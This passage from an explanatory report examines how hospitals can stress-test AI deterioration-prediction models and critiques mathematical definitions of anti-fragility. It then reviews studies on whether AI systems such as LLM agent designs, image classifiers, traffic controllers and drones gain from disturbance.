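| None | 140 | 60 | | |
| Laboratory results two hours late | 126 | 58 | 2 days | 1.0 |
| No respiratory rate | 84 | 40 | 1 hour | 0.1 |
| Lactate in the wrong unit | 143 | 180 | 6 hours | 0 |

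The model makes two fewer detections a day when the respiratory rate is missing, four times the loss caused by late laboratory results. But someone notices the missing rate within an hour. Late results go unnoticed for much longer, so they cause about twelve times as many lost detections before anyone reacts. The hospital would therefore gain more from an alarm for late results than from a backup for respiratory rates.

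The wrong unit raises the score of every patient with a lactate result, so the model catches slightly more deteriorations but produces three times as many alerts. A tester who measured only sensitivity might conclude that the model had benefited from the fault.

Detection times from such a test are probably too short, because staff who know that a test is under way look harder for problems. The team can reduce this bias by not telling the on-call staff when a fault will occur. The team also has to run the part of the test that measures detection times at normal speed, even if it replays the rest faster.

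### Finding a weakness is not the same as gaining from it

When a test reveals a weakness, the system stays just as fragile until someone fixes the weakness. Flowerday and colleagues treat chaos engineering as an activity and anti-fragility as a property that a system may or may not gain from it.

Suppose the hospital adds a check for implausible lactate values, injects the same fault again and notices it within a minute. This shows that the repair works for lactate. A better test would use a related fault that the team had not prepared for, such as temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Flowerday and colleagues likewise require that engineers don't tailor the repair to the event that prompted it.

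The operators of an industrial plant usually can't compare the old and new versions of a system under the same disturbance, because they have only one plant, but a hospital with a test copy of its system can run both versions through the same replay.

### Staged rollout

After a silent trial, a hospital can show the alerts to one ward, then a few, then all of them. At each stage, it checks how staff respond and whether other work suffers, and it stops if the results cross a limit set beforehand. This staged rollout is the first time anyone sees how the alerts affect behaviour. If the hospital chooses the order of the wards at random, it can fairly compare wards that have the alerts with those still waiting.

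*Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* examined how hospitals introduced models that predict patient deterioration. Of the groups it covered, 71% reported a silent or similar live evaluation, lasting 4.4 months on average, and half ran a small clinical trial, lasting 10.1 months on average. Every group that reported fewer deaths had run a small trial, but this doesn't show that trials save lives, because a group without one would have found it harder to detect a fall in deaths. Only two groups measured their model's performance in the same way before and after introducing it, so it is usually impossible to tell whether a model got worse once staff began to act on it.

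Published evidence from the later stages is still scarce. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for peer-reviewed studies of how clinical AI performs and how hospitals oversee it after development. They included only 18 studies, few of which monitored a system in live use.

### What regulators expect before release

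Silent trials are not a standard legal requirement. Adelaide University said in February 2026 that there were no formal guidelines for conducting them, and its researchers hope the trials will become mandatory.

In the United States, companies generally need the FDA's permission to sell an AI system that counts as a medical device. Mastrianni and colleagues report that the FDA has cleared more than 87 AI triage devices. They took the sensitivity and specificity of 24 of them from the FDA's public decision summaries. These figures measure how well a device reads scans, but the delay it causes for other patients depends on how busy the hospital is.

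A silent trial can need approval. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that US ethics boards can usually give these trials a faster review, but must decide whether the system is a medical device, in which case additional requirements apply. The guide also calls for stress tests on unusual inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants, before a system moves to the next stage.

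The EU AI Act's binding robustness requirements will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, manufacturers must still meet the EU's medical device rules, which require a clinical evaluation before a product is sold. Article 15 of the AI Act does not require a silent trial, so manufacturers could demonstrate robustness in other ways.

In the UK, how a silent trial is approved seems to depend on whether the hospital treats it as research. Hunter and colleagues obtained approval from the national research authorities. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes another silent trial in the National Health Service (NHS), which local managers could approve as a service evaluation. The team followed non-binding guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists. It also used the results to prepare a safety case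 under DCB0160, the NHS standard in England for managing the clinical risks of new software. In a safety case, the hospital sets out what could go wrong and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The results of a silent trial or a fault test would be useful evidence for this, particularly if they show how long staff take to notice a failure.

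## How can anti-fragility be defined and measured mathematically?

A stress test shows how a system responds to a disturbance, but researchers must still decide which measurements would count as a gain. They have based formulas on three ideas: variation in conditions raises the system's average performance, the system handles a stressor better after exposure to it, or the gap between its performance and the best possible performance shrinks over time. Each idea has some merit, but a system can satisfy any of these formulas without gaining anything from disturbance.

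### Sensitivity to variation in the tails

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, start from fragility. A coffee cup survives thousands of small knocks and breaks in one fall, so they ask how much the rare, large losses grow when conditions become more variable. Let x be an outcome, such as a model's performance on one day, and f(x) its probability density. The analyst chooses a centre Ω, such as normal performance, and a lower level K that marks a serious failure, then calculates two quantities:

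s⁻ = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, over all x below Ω

ξ = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, over all x below K

The lower deviation s⁻ is the average shortfall below the centre, with good days counted as zero. The tail shortfall ξ is the part of s⁻ that comes from serious failures. Fragility is the rate at which the tail shortfall grows as the lower deviation grows:

fragility at K = ∂ξ / ∂s⁻

Suppose two hypothetical ward models normally catch 80% of deteriorations, and their hospital regards anything below 70% as a serious failure. In 100 calm days, each model catches 75% on ten days and at least 80% on the rest. For both, the average shortfall below 80%, s⁻, is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and ξ is 0 because neither model falls below 70%. The next 100 days are more turbulent.

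| | Model with many mild losses | Model with one severe loss |
|---|---|---|
| Days below 80% | 20 days at 75% | 10 days at 75%, 1 day at 30% |
| Lower deviation s⁻ | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Tail shortfall ξ | 0 | 0.005 |
| Increase in ξ ÷ increase in s⁻ | 0 | 1 |

The average shortfall doubled for both models. For one, the whole increase came from a single day when it missed most of the deteriorations.

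Serious failures are rare, so a hospital would struggle to estimate ξ from experience. Taleb and Douady's main theorem offers another route, through the shape of the response to an outside condition. Let x now measure that condition, with lower values worse, and let φ(x) be the resulting performance. They assume that performance rises with x below the centre, and they scale it so that φ(Ω) = Ω. Performance is then more fragile than the condition itself if and only if

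∫ w(x) φ″(x) dx < 0, over all x below Ω

Here φ″ is the curvature of the response and w is a weight that depends on the distribution of x. If K is low enough, w is positive far below the centre and negative just below it. A response that is concave (curves downwards) in very bad conditions therefore makes performance more fragile. Each further step of stress does more damage than the last on a concave curve, and does less damage or brings a larger gain on a convex one.

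Taleb and Douady argue that anything still unbroken must have a concave response to harm. If the damage from a fall were proportional to its height, so that a one-millimetre jump did a small but fixed share of the damage of a thirty-foot fall, ordinary movement would kill a person within hours.

### A quick test for curvature

Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund, turned this link into a test that needs only three results:

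H = [f(α + Δ) + f(α − Δ)] / 2 − f(α)

In this formula, f(α) is the result at stress level α, and Δ is a step up or down in stress. If larger results are better, a clearly negative H indicates fragility, an H near zero indicates robustness, and a positive H indicates anti-fragility.

Taleb and Douady apply the idea to a government that expects unemployment of 9% and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. Those two deficits average 312.5 billion, so a forecast that treats unemployment as fixed at 9% understates the expected deficit by 112.5 billion.

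A hospital could test the effect of late laboratory results in the same way. If a model catches 76% of deteriorations when results are one hour late, 72% at two hours and 56% at three hours, then H is (0.76 + 0.56) / 2 − 0.72 = −0.06. A single test at two hours would have shown an acceptable 72% and missed the steep drop at three hours. Taleb and Douady give the example of Dexia, a bank that got into financial distress a few days after passing a stress test.

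The test can work even if the measurements are biased. Taleb and colleagues compare the test to an inaccurate tape measure, which gives the wrong height for a child but still shows whether the child is growing. A simulated ward that overstates a model's accuracy by a constant amount would still give the right H. This fails if the bias changes with the level of stress, which seems likely in a simulation that leaves out how staff react. Taleb and Douady also advise repeating the test with larger steps, because a curve can bend one way near α and the other way further out.

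### Jensen gain

The same comparison works for a stressor with any pattern of variation. Let S be the varying stressor, U(s) the system's performance at stress level s, and E the average:

Jensen gain = E[U(S)] − U(E[S])

The Jensen gain is average performance under a varying stressor minus performance under a constant stressor of the same average size. It is named after Jensen's inequality, which implies that the gain is never negative if performance, U, is a convex function of the stressor. H is the Jensen gain for a stressor that alternates between two levels.

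Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, use a similar measure to plan cancer treatment. They compare two equal doses of a drug with an uneven pair, such as 120% and 80% of the usual dose. With a typical S-shaped response, uneven doses work better in the lower range, where the curve steepens, and worse in the upper range, where it levels off. "Anti-fragile" therefore describes a response over a stated range, and the same system can be fragile outside it.

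De la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026) also report a "Jensen gap" in *When Stress Becomes Signal*, but they calculate it from their estimates of the stress that reaches a system, not from how well the system does its task.

### Why one number is not enough

Average performance can improve even when performance on the worst days drops sharply. Suppose that in turbulent weeks, the share of patient deteriorations a model detects is two percentage points higher than usual on nine days out of ten and ten points lower on the tenth. Its average rises by 0.8 points, but the model is more likely than usual to miss a patient who deteriorates on the tenth day.

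For this reason, Taleb and Douady hold that anti-fragility "necessitates at least two" figures. The first is for losses, where fragility must stay below a chosen bound at every level below the centre. The second is for large gains, which must grow at least as fast as they would under a linear response as conditions become more variable.

Their examples include trial and error in which each failure causes a small loss and the gain from a success has no upper limit. This fits a search for new drugs better than a ward alarm, which can catch at most 100% of deteriorations. Their table of possible responses classifies S-shaped curves, which limit both losses and gains, as robust. Most accuracy measures have a minimum and a maximum, so "robust" may be the best label many AI systems could get under this definition.

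### When curvature gives the wrong answer

A frozen model that performs best at the average condition can't have a positive Jensen gain, whatever the shape of its performance curve. U(s) is at most U(E[S]) for every s, so the average of U(S) is also at most U(E[S]). This case is probably common, because developers usually fit models to typical conditions.

For example, suppose developers trained a model at a hospital where 10% of patients have a lactate result. The model catches 80% of deteriorations at that share, 78% if the share falls to 5%, and 79% if it rises to 15%. If the share alternates between 5% and 15%, the Jensen gain is −1.5 points. Now suppose the developers improve the model so that it catches 82% at the 10% share and the same as before at the other two. The Jensen gain falls to −3.5 points, so a hospital that selected models by Jensen gain would reject the new model, even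 though it is at least as good as the old one at all three shares.

Taleb and West would probably accept the negative result as correct, since they point out that any smooth response with a ceiling must become concave near it, so a system at its peak can only lose from variation. Their point is fair, but it makes Jensen gain a poor target for developers.

Jensen gain can also be positive when stress does nothing but harm. Let performance be an AUROC that starts at 0.9 and sinks towards 0.5, which is no better than chance:

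U(s) = 0.5 + 0.4 exp(−s)

| Stress | Average performance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.900 |
| Alternates between 0 and 2 | 0.727 |
| Constant at 1 | 0.647 |

Alternating stress gives better average performance than constant stress of the same average size, with a Jensen gain of 0.080, even though every increase in stress lowers performance. The gain arises because the curve flattens out. Raising stress from 0 to 1 lowers performance by 0.253, but raising it from 1 to 2 lowers it by only 0.093, because the model is already close to useless at high stress. If a hospital had to make two disruptive software changes, this result would be a reason to make them in the same week and leave the next week calm, but not a reason to make the changes in the first place.

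Taleb and West offer several possible replies. They recognize this kind of convexity, observing that harm levels off once something is completely broken. In one graph's caption, they reserve "antifragile" for convex sections where the curve is rising, which would exclude this curve. But their formal definition of local anti-fragility omits that condition and requires only that the response be convex over the range, or that its average rise with variation. For global anti-fragility, they also require limited losses, which doesn't obviously exclude this curve, because its performance never falls below 0.5.

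Requiring the curve to rise is an unreliable safeguard, because its direction depends on how the analyst labels the axis. Plotted against calm instead of stress, the same curve rises and is still convex. A better safeguard is to compare performance under varying stress with performance under no stress. Here the difference is 0.727 − 0.900 = −0.173, which is a loss.

### Performance before and after

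Flowerday and colleagues add a comparison over time. Let θ be the original system and Φ(θ, s) the system after it has adapted to stressor s:

post-disruption gain = U(Φ(θ, s), s) − U(θ, s)

Under one definition, a system is anti-fragile only if its Jensen gain and its post-disruption gain are both positive over a limited range of stressors. In the numerical example given with this definition, the stressor ε is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5, so its average is 0 and the average of ε² is 1/12.

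| | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1 − 0.3ε² | 1 + 0.2ε² |
| At ε = 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| At ε = 0.5 or −0.5 | 0.925 | 1.050 |
| Average | 0.975 | 1.017 |
| Jensen gain | −0.025 | +0.017 |

The post-disruption gain is (1 + 0.2ε²) − (1 − 0.3ε²) = 0.5ε². It is zero when there is no disturbance and reaches 0.125 at the extremes.

The example does not quite match the definition. The equations calculate Jensen gain for the original system, which fails with a gain of −0.025, but the example uses the adapted system's gain of +0.017. The example is probably closer to what Flowerday and colleagues intend, because otherwise a system that began fragile and learned from its failures could never qualify as anti-fragile.

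Even on that reading, the requirement is strange, because the adapted system performs worst when there is no disturbance. A more typical repair would reduce the damage without reversing it, for instance by changing performance from 1 − 0.3ε² to 1 − 0.1ε². This system would do better under every disturbance and equally well without one, but its Jensen gain would be −0.008, so it would fail the requirement. If 1 is a perfect score, no system that scores 1 in normal conditions can pass.

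A system can also meet both conditions without gaining anything from disturbance. For example, a routine software update might add 0.01 at every stress level to the performance of the model whose AUROC falls from 0.9 towards 0.5. The model's Jensen gain would stay at 0.080 and its post-disruption gain would be 0.01, so it would pass both tests even though stress only harms it and the update was unrelated to the disturbance.

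Flowerday and colleagues' formula for post-disruption gain has no term for the cause of the gain, so it does not exclude gains from a general update. Their verbal definition does exclude them, because it requires the disruption to cause the improvement. Their rule against repairs tailored to one event excludes only narrow patches.

They also propose a score that adds four normalised quantities: Jensen gain, post-disruption gain, the reduction in susceptibility and the improvement in recovery time. The analyst chooses weights that sum to one. In a weighted sum, high values can offset a low one. With equal weights and values of −0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the score is +0.2, although the negative Jensen gain means that the system does not meet their definition of anti-fragility. Reporting the four values separately would be safer.

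*Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Mujumdar, Mohalik and Badrinath, 2018) defines anti-fragility without performance curves, for agents that reach a goal by planning a sequence of actions. An agent is fragile to a set of hazards if, for some task, every plan risks a hazard that leaves the agent with no way to reach the goal. It is anti-fragile if, whenever it is fragile, it eventually becomes robust or resilient to those hazards. This definition is easy to check, but an agent that was never fragile satisfies it automatically. It also doesn't require that a hazard caused the improvement.

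### A shrinking gap to the best policy

Jin and Lee object that Taleb's approach looks at the distribution of a single payoff, whereas AI systems and their environments keep changing. They measure how far a system falls short of the best available policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a ward model, it could be the rule for deciding which patients get an alert. If Δ(t) is the gap in period t, the average gap over T periods, which they call regret, is

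R(T) = [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T)] / T

A system is anti-fragile if R(T) decreases as T grows, apart from random fluctuations, and fragile if R(T) increases. Nobody knows the best possible policy for a real ward, so Jin and Lee also allow a comparison with the best feasible policy. For this comparison, a hospital might use a model trained afterwards on each month's complete records.

This definition doesn't require the environment to change, so ordinary learning can count as anti-fragile. The table compares two hypothetical systems. For each one, it shows the share of deteriorations that the system misses but the best policy would catch.

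| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning in an unchanging hospital** | | | | |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Average gap so far | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| **Getting worse after month 2** | | | | |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Average gap so far | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Both systems count as anti-fragile over these four months. One has faced no stressor and has only seen more patients. The other has been getting worse since the second month, but its average gap keeps falling because it started so badly. Plotting each month's gap alongside the average would show this decline.

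The gap between a system and the best policy can also shrink because the best policy has become worse. If a new order set makes lactate results less informative, the best achievable sensitivity might fall from 85% to 80%. A system that stays at 75% would then halve its gap without helping any more patients.

Jin and Lee would probably reply that real environments change. They write that a constant gap is rare in practice because new threats accumulate unless someone deals with them. They also distinguish anti-fragility from ordinary online learning, in which an algorithm updates itself as data arrive. They argue that most such algorithms treat a disruption as a loss to limit, while an anti-fragile system uses it like a vaccination against later ones. The vaccination comparison is the right idea, but their formula omits it. To include it, they would have to require the gap to shrink more with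 disruptions than without them.

### A loss that grows more slowly than change

An earlier definition by one of the same researchers does require a changing environment. Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, relates a system's total regret to V, the total amount of change in its environment. One way to measure V is to add up how far the best decision moves from each period to the next. The system is anti-fragile if

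total regret = h(V)

where h is never negative, never greater than V and strictly concave, so that each additional unit of change adds less regret than the one before. This must hold for every sequence in which the best decision stays constant for blocks of K periods and can change between blocks. A smaller K is harder to achieve. Jin acknowledges that K = 1, where the best decision can change every period, would call for something like perfect prediction.

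Suppose total regret is the square root of V, and the environment changes by one unit a week. After 100 weeks, total regret is 10, an average of 0.10 a week. After 400 weeks, it is 20, an average of 0.05 a week. Average weekly regret has halved even though the environment kept changing. A system that can learn only in a stable environment would fail this demanding standard.

Even so, the system does not gain from change in the ordinary sense. If V can grow without limit, a strictly concave function that is never negative must keep rising, because once it started to fall, it would fall ever more steeply until it became negative. More change therefore always means more total regret, although the regret grows at a slowing rate. The loss curve with a misleading Jensen gain, 0.4(1 − exp(−s)) at stress s, has the same shape. Regret measures the distance from the best policy, so actual performance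 could still improve if change also made better results possible, but the definition does not require that.

Theorists have constructed environments in which the best decision moves so unpredictably that no algorithm can keep the average gap shrinking. Some would say this makes the standard impossible to meet, but Jin replies that real environments are often more regular than these worst cases. For example, a hospital that alternates between influenza season and the rest of the year has only a few recurring conditions. Once a system has learned to recognise them, further switches worsen its decisions only slightly. Jin concedes that existing methods of this kind fall short when entirely new conditions keep appearing, as at the start of a pandemic.

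### An experiment with two copies

What these formulas lack is a comparison with the same system without the disturbance. Jin comes close to this when discussing measurement in practice, arguing that one system's history is not enough and that researchers should expose systems to different levels of stress in controlled experiments. A hospital could do so with two copies of its system, on the kind of test installation that it would use to inject faults:

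1. The team copies the system together with its procedure for learning or retraining. It writes down the stressors, the performance measure and the smallest gain worth having.
2. One copy learns from a period that contains the stressors. The control copy learns from ordinary data with the same number of patients and deteriorations. Both get the same number of updates, the same computing time and the same hours of staff work.
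3. The team stops all learning, so that neither copy can adapt during the test.
4. The team tests both copies on stressors that neither has met, and again in normal conditions.

For an unseen stressor s′, the result of interest is

gain from exposure = U(stressed copy, s′) − U(control copy, s′)

This is the stressed copy's improvement over the original system minus the control copy's improvement over it. The original's performance appears in both improvements and cancels out.

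This formula gives the right answer in the cases where the others failed. Two copies of a frozen model stay identical, so the gain is exactly zero, whatever the shape of the model's response. Ordinary learning and unrelated software updates help both copies about equally, so their effects largely cancel out.

The invented results below show the share of deteriorations that each version catches at the same alert rate.

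| Test | Original | Control copy | Stressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 70% | 72% | 71% |
| Stressors that the stressed copy has met | 58% | 60% | 68% |
| Unseen stressors, average | 58% | 61% | 64% |
| Worst unseen stressor | 50% | 52% | 53% |

The stressed copy scores ten points higher than the original on the stressors it was exposed to. This post-disruption gain greatly overstates the benefit of exposure. On unseen stressors, the stressed copy improves by six points, and the control copy improves by three without any disturbance. The gain from exposure is therefore three points.

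Exposure also lowered the stressed copy's detection rate by one point in normal conditions. If q is the share of deteriorations that occur under such stressors, the stressed copy catches more overall only when 3q is greater than 1 − q, so q must exceed 25%. On a ward where disturbances are rarer than that, the control copy is the better choice, even though the stressed copy has gained from stress. The worst result matters too, for the reason Taleb and Douady give. The stressed copy would have been unsafe if it had caught only 40% of deteriorations under the worst unseen stressor, even with a higher average.

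The choice of unseen stressors determines how broad a claim the hospital can make. If the stressed copy learned from laboratory results that were two hours late, a test with a three-hour delay shows whether what it learned also helps with longer delays. A test with missing respiratory rates shows whether it helps with a different kind of fault. Showing that a system widens its range of safe operation, as in Jin and Lee's idea, requires evidence from tests with different kinds of faults.

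The comparison needs more than one pair of copies, because two versions of a model can differ by chance, as D'Amour and colleagues showed. If ten pairs gave an average gain of three points with a standard deviation of four, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 5.9 points, which barely excludes zero.

One possible objection is that the stressed copy simply saw more varied data. Jin, who suggested defining stress partly by how diverse and novel the examples are, would probably not mind. But the hospital may want to know whether it could get the same variety without the disruption. A third copy trained on ordinary records from several other hospitals would help answer that.

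Testing more copies could also show how much stress is useful. One group might experience no stress, and others mild, moderate or severe stress. If later performance on unseen stressors rises up to the moderate level and then falls, the team has found the range in which more stress helps. Two further copies could receive the same average amount of stress, one at a constant level and the other in bursts, to test Taleb's idea that variation itself is beneficial. Comparing both with the unstressed copy would show whether the better pattern improves performance or is only less harmful.

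Exposure to stressors on a live ward would cause missed deteriorations that the final test does not count. Suppose the stressors cut the share of deteriorations caught by ten percentage points for three weeks, a loss of 30 point-weeks. Afterwards, the stressed copy catches 3 points more under similar stressors and 1 point less otherwise. If 40% of later deteriorations occur under such stressors, its overall advantage is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points, and it would need 50 weeks to make up for the loss. Replaying recorded data avoids this loss because no patient depends on the alerts.

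## Has any AI system been shown to gain from disturbance?

Training an AI system on disturbances can make it better at handling them, and in some experiments from 2026 it did so without measurably reducing performance in normal conditions. But nobody seems to have run the full two-copy comparison yet, with a matched control, unseen disturbances, a test in normal conditions and repeated runs. Some researchers use "anti-fragile" to describe something other than performance, and some of the systems they call anti-fragile perform worse under stress.

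### Five ways to organise language models

De la Chica and colleagues developed CAFE, the Cognitive Antifragility Framework for Evaluation, to look for signs that a system could learn from stress. They tried it on five designs that use language models to assess the risks facing a bank. The simplest calls a model once. The other four split the work among specialists, stage a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, add a controller that can ask for a stricter answer, or combine three independent analyses.

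The researchers generated 50 clean prompts and ten disturbed versions of each. The disturbed versions contained varying amounts of contradiction, excess detail, ambiguity and outdated information. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 on four qualities, including coherence and how well it resolved contradictions. The table gives the average of the four scores. The last two columns show CAFE's "Jensen gap" and the typical error of the curves used to calculate it.

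| Design | Clean prompts | Disturbed prompts | Fall in quality | Jensen gap | Error of fitted curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 0.831 | 0.566 | 31.8% | 0.079 | 0.104 |
| Specialists | 0.814 | 0.547 | 32.8% | 0.087 | 0.116 |
| Debate | 0.834 | 0.553 | 33.7% | 0.078 | 0.113 |
| Controller | 0.821 | 0.553 | 32.6% | 0.081 | 0.115 |
| Three analysts | 0.840 | 0.543 | 35.4% | 0.098 | 0.129 |

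Quality fell by about a third in every design. The scoring may explain some of this drop, because the judge penalises answers that ignore a contradiction, and clean prompts contain no contradictions. Even so, CAFE classes all five designs as "antifragility-compatible", because each has a Jensen gap clearly above zero.

This gap does not measure performance. To calculate it, CAFE first fits curves that predict the judge's scores from the amount of each type of stress in a prompt. It then works backwards from the actual scores to estimate how much stress each prompt seems to have caused. Finally, it compares the spread of these estimates with the spread of the stress that the researchers put in:

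Jensen gap = variance of reconstructed stress − variance of designed stress

Each variance is the sum over the four types of stress. A positive gap means the scores varied as if the prompts had differed more than they did.

Ordinary noise could have this effect. Suppose a prompt has a contradiction level of 0.4. If the answer gets exactly the predicted scores, the reconstructed level is also 0.4, but slightly worse scores might give 0.5 and slightly better ones 0.3. Random variation in the scores thus tends to spread out the estimates, and the fitted curves left more than half of the variation in scores unexplained. Ranking the designs by the error of their curves gives almost the same order as ranking them by Jensen gap. With only five designs this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the gap may partly measure how erratic the scores are.

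De la Chica and colleagues don't claim that any of the designs already gains from stress. They see a positive gap as an opportunity because the extra variation could help a later learning mechanism decide how to adapt, for example by sending contradictory prompts to a debate, but they did not build such a mechanism. They also acknowledge that they tested only one subject area and relied on an automatic judge. The obvious next experiment is to let several designs learn from disturbed prompts and check whether those with larger gaps improve more.

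### Removing parts of a neural network

In *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning* (2023), Pravin, Martino and colleagues treated removing a network's parameters as a form of stress. They set more and more parameters to zero in four types of image classifier, then measured accuracy on ordinary images and on images altered to cause mistakes.

One test compares a network's accuracy after some parameters are removed with a baseline in which accuracy falls in proportion to the share removed. If accuracy stays above that baseline on average, the parameters are called antifragile. For example, a network that loses half the parameters in one layer and keeps 80% of its original accuracy is well above the 50% baseline. The network is still less accurate than it was before, and most engineers would call this redundancy.

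Some networks worked fairly well even after all of a layer's parameters were removed. Pravin and colleagues explain that the next step in the network had stored statistics from training and continued to pass them on. Removing parameters occasionally raised accuracy, but the network had learned nothing from losing them.

The researchers also used their scores to decide which layers to keep training. Networks trained this way coped better with altered images than normally trained networks did. However, both kinds of network trained only on ordinary images. The researchers used the attack only to identify which layers to leave alone, and they measured the benefit with the same type of attack.

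### Traffic that keeps getting worse

A city can reduce congestion in its centre by using traffic lights to limit how many cars enter. In *Antifragile perimeter control* (2024), Sun, Makridis and colleagues simulated a system that learns by trial and error how many cars to admit. It first trained on 50 simulated rush hours with normal traffic. Each of the next 25 was more disruptive than the one before. The final one had either 12,000 extra vehicles, about a third of normal demand, or 30% less road capacity in the centre.

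The system faced each larger disruption before training on it, which makes this a better test than repeating familiar disruptions. The researchers compared the system with a standard learning system by the total time all vehicles spent on the roads.

| | Extra traffic | Lost road capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Average time saved over the 25 rush hours | 10.7% | 18.5% |
| Time saved in the worst rush hour | 27.6% | 41.9% |

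These are large improvements, but both systems had learned from the same disruptions, so the comparison shows only that the new system was better. Showing that disruption had improved it would have required comparing it with a copy that continued training with normal traffic.

The new system also received information on how quickly the number of cars was changing, and it was rewarded for leaving some spare room in the centre. When Sun and colleagues removed the reward for spare room, total time in the worst rush hour with lost capacity rose by only about 3%. The better information therefore probably explains most of the system's advantage.

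Sun and colleagues measured anti-fragility by the skewness of total time over the disrupted rush hours. Skewness is positive if a few results are far worse than the rest, so they treat positive values as a sign of fragility and negative values as a sign of anti-fragility. With extra traffic, the new system scored 0.43 and the standard one 0.84. Both are fragile by this measure, so the researchers call their system only "relatively" anti-fragile. They accept that full anti-fragility may be impossible for traffic control, because a large enough disruption will overwhelm any road network.

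Skewness has a weakness similar to that of Jensen gain. Once the roads are completely blocked, further disruption adds delay more slowly, so the skewness stops rising and can fall. A system that has failed completely can then look less fragile than one that is still working. Sun and colleagues saw the start of this in the standard system, whose skewness levelled off as the centre became gridlocked.

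### Drones under attack

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, trained several navigation policies for a drone, each to withstand a different level of interference. Their system switches between these policies as an attack changes. In simulations, it earned higher rewards than methods with a single fixed policy, including when an attacker fed the drone false position data. The system had not trained on that kind of attack, so this is good evidence of robustness to an unfamiliar disturbance. But Panda and Guo did not compare it with a copy that had never experienced interference, so the results don't show whether the system gained from disturbance.

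They also offer a proof that the system's performance improves under unseen attacks, but the proof shows only that a lower limit on performance rises over time. Performance itself could still fall, for instance from 0.9 to 0.8 while the lower limit rose from 0.5 to 0.6. Even if performance did improve, the system might only be finding the best of its existing policies after each change, which would be resilience rather than anti-fragility.

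### Fourteen attacks on an industrial testbed

Flowerday and colleagues used public data from a testbed for industrial control systems to look for improvement over repeated attacks. They measured how far 65 data channels strayed from their normal values during 14 attacks, which lasted between 56 and 628 seconds. The average deviation tended to be smaller in later attacks. The rank correlation between an attack's position in the sequence and its deviation was −0.688 (p = 0.007), where −1 would mean that every attack caused a smaller deviation than the one before.

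A system that learned from each attack could produce this pattern, but so could a series of attacks that happened to get milder. The data don't identify the type of each attack, so nobody can compare attacks of the same type. The system is also not known to have adapted between attacks. Flowerday and colleagues therefore treat the trend as a reason for further research and do not claim that the system gained from the attacks.

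The background conditions could have changed too. Even between attacks, the channels were on average 1.53 standard deviations from their normal values, compared with 2.23 during attacks. If the plant was slowly settling down, the deviation during attacks would fall as well. Comparing each attack with the minutes just before it would help separate the two explanations.

### What image models gain and lose

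Adversarial training provides some of the clearest evidence that AI systems can learn from stress. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested it on two models that recognise where a photograph was taken. Beforehand, neither model had any robustness to photographs altered to fool it. After standard adversarial training, the better checkpoints identified the right place for more than half of such photographs.

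Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, by an amount that depended heavily on the method. With a gentler form, one model identified 47.3% of attacked photographs and lost 4.6 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary ones. Standard adversarial training exceeded 47.3% only after the model had lost 14.3 points on ordinary photographs, and it eventually reached 56.1% on attacked ones.

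Whether the gentler method is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If q is the share of photographs that are attacked, the trained model is more accurate overall when 47.3q is greater than 4.6(1 − q), or when q is above about 9%. Few ordinary users would face that many attacks. A security company might, or it might care much more about errors on attacked photographs.

A broader comparison, *VanillaBench* (2026), also found a large loss of accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, adversarially trained models were 50–84% accurate on such images, while the reference model without this training reached 93.6%. Differences in design explain some of that gap, but a substantial gap remained between models with the same architecture.

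Mixing in more ordinary images can reduce the loss of accuracy. In one experiment in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), giving ordinary images more weight raised a small network's accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% on those images and from 43.5% to 44.9% under the strongest attack. A larger network gained 0.4 points on ordinary images but lost 1.6 points under that attack.

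These models became better at handling attacks by training on them. But the figures don't show whether that training would also help with other changes, such as fog or a new camera. Jin and Lee say examples like these show only partial aspects of anti-fragility. One of their examples is Adversarial NLI, a project that improved language models over several rounds by collecting inputs that fooled them.

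### Agents that practise with faulty tools

Agents can lose much less performance in normal conditions. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents with simulated users who were vague or changed their minds, and with tools that failed or returned misleading results. At most half of the practice attempts contained such noise. The researchers made the noise harder only once the agent's success rate with noise was within five percentage points of its rate without noise.

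In noisy tests of six kinds of customer service and everyday tasks, the agents trained with noise succeeded more often than agents trained with the same learning algorithm without it. Their average success rate was 25.9% versus 22.1% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 32.1% versus 27.5% for one with 32 billion. They also did better on standard tests without noise, perhaps because practising with noise taught them generally useful skills, such as checking results and recovering from mistakes. However, the main results do not separate familiar kinds of noise from new ones, so the agents may have improved only on the kinds of problems they had practised.

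The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar result for another model, with large gains under noise and equal or slightly better scores on standard tests. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the model comes from Meituan, a Chinese technology company that also employs some of Chen's colleagues.

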